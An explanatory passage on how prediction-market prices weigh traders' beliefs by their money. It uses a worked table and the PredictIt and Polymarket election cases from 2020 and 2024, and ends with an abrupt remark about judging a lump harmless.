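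Suppose a candidate's supporters put the chance of victory at 70 percent and everyone else puts it at 40 percent. When the two groups have equal amounts of money, a contract that pays a dollar if the candidate wins trades at 55 cents. If the candidate loses, the supporters are left with a third of the money and the others with two-thirds. At the next similar election, the price is 50 cents, although nobody has changed their mind.

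| | Supporters' share of the money | Supporters' belief | Others' belief | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First election | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55 cents |
| Next election, after a loss | 33% | 70% | 40% | 50 cents |
| Next election, after a win | 64% | 70% | 40% | 59 cents |

This kind of correction is slow if elections are years apart and new supporters keep arriving with new money. It also moves the price in the wrong direction whenever the less accurate group wins. A wealthy, well-informed trader can correct a price much faster by betting heavily against the crowd, but only if the rules allow it. The American site PredictIt limited each person to 850 dollars per contract. For weeks after Trump had lost the 2020 election, his contracts there still sold for about ten cents or more, because his supporters kept buying and nobody could bet enough against them.

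During the 2024 campaign, a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Trump through Polymarket, which did not limit the size of bets. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had no political motive and had commissioned polls asking people how they expected their neighbors to vote. On the eve of the election, Polymarket prices implied that Trump had about a 60 percent chance of winning, while the main forecasts based on public polls were close to even. The trader, who was the largest bettor, seems to have been acting on private information, although observers had wondered whether enthusiastic supporters had inflated the price.

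Trump won, but one result is weak evidence about which forecast was better. A victory is only 1.2 times as likely if the true chance is 60 percent as if it is 50 percent. Even a long record of accurate prices would show only that the market as a whole was well informed. A bettor loyal to a candidate may respond to a loss by quitting, blaming fraud or trying again with fresh money, and the price can become more accurate in all three cases. And when someone decides that a lump is harmless, no trader is betting against that judgment.
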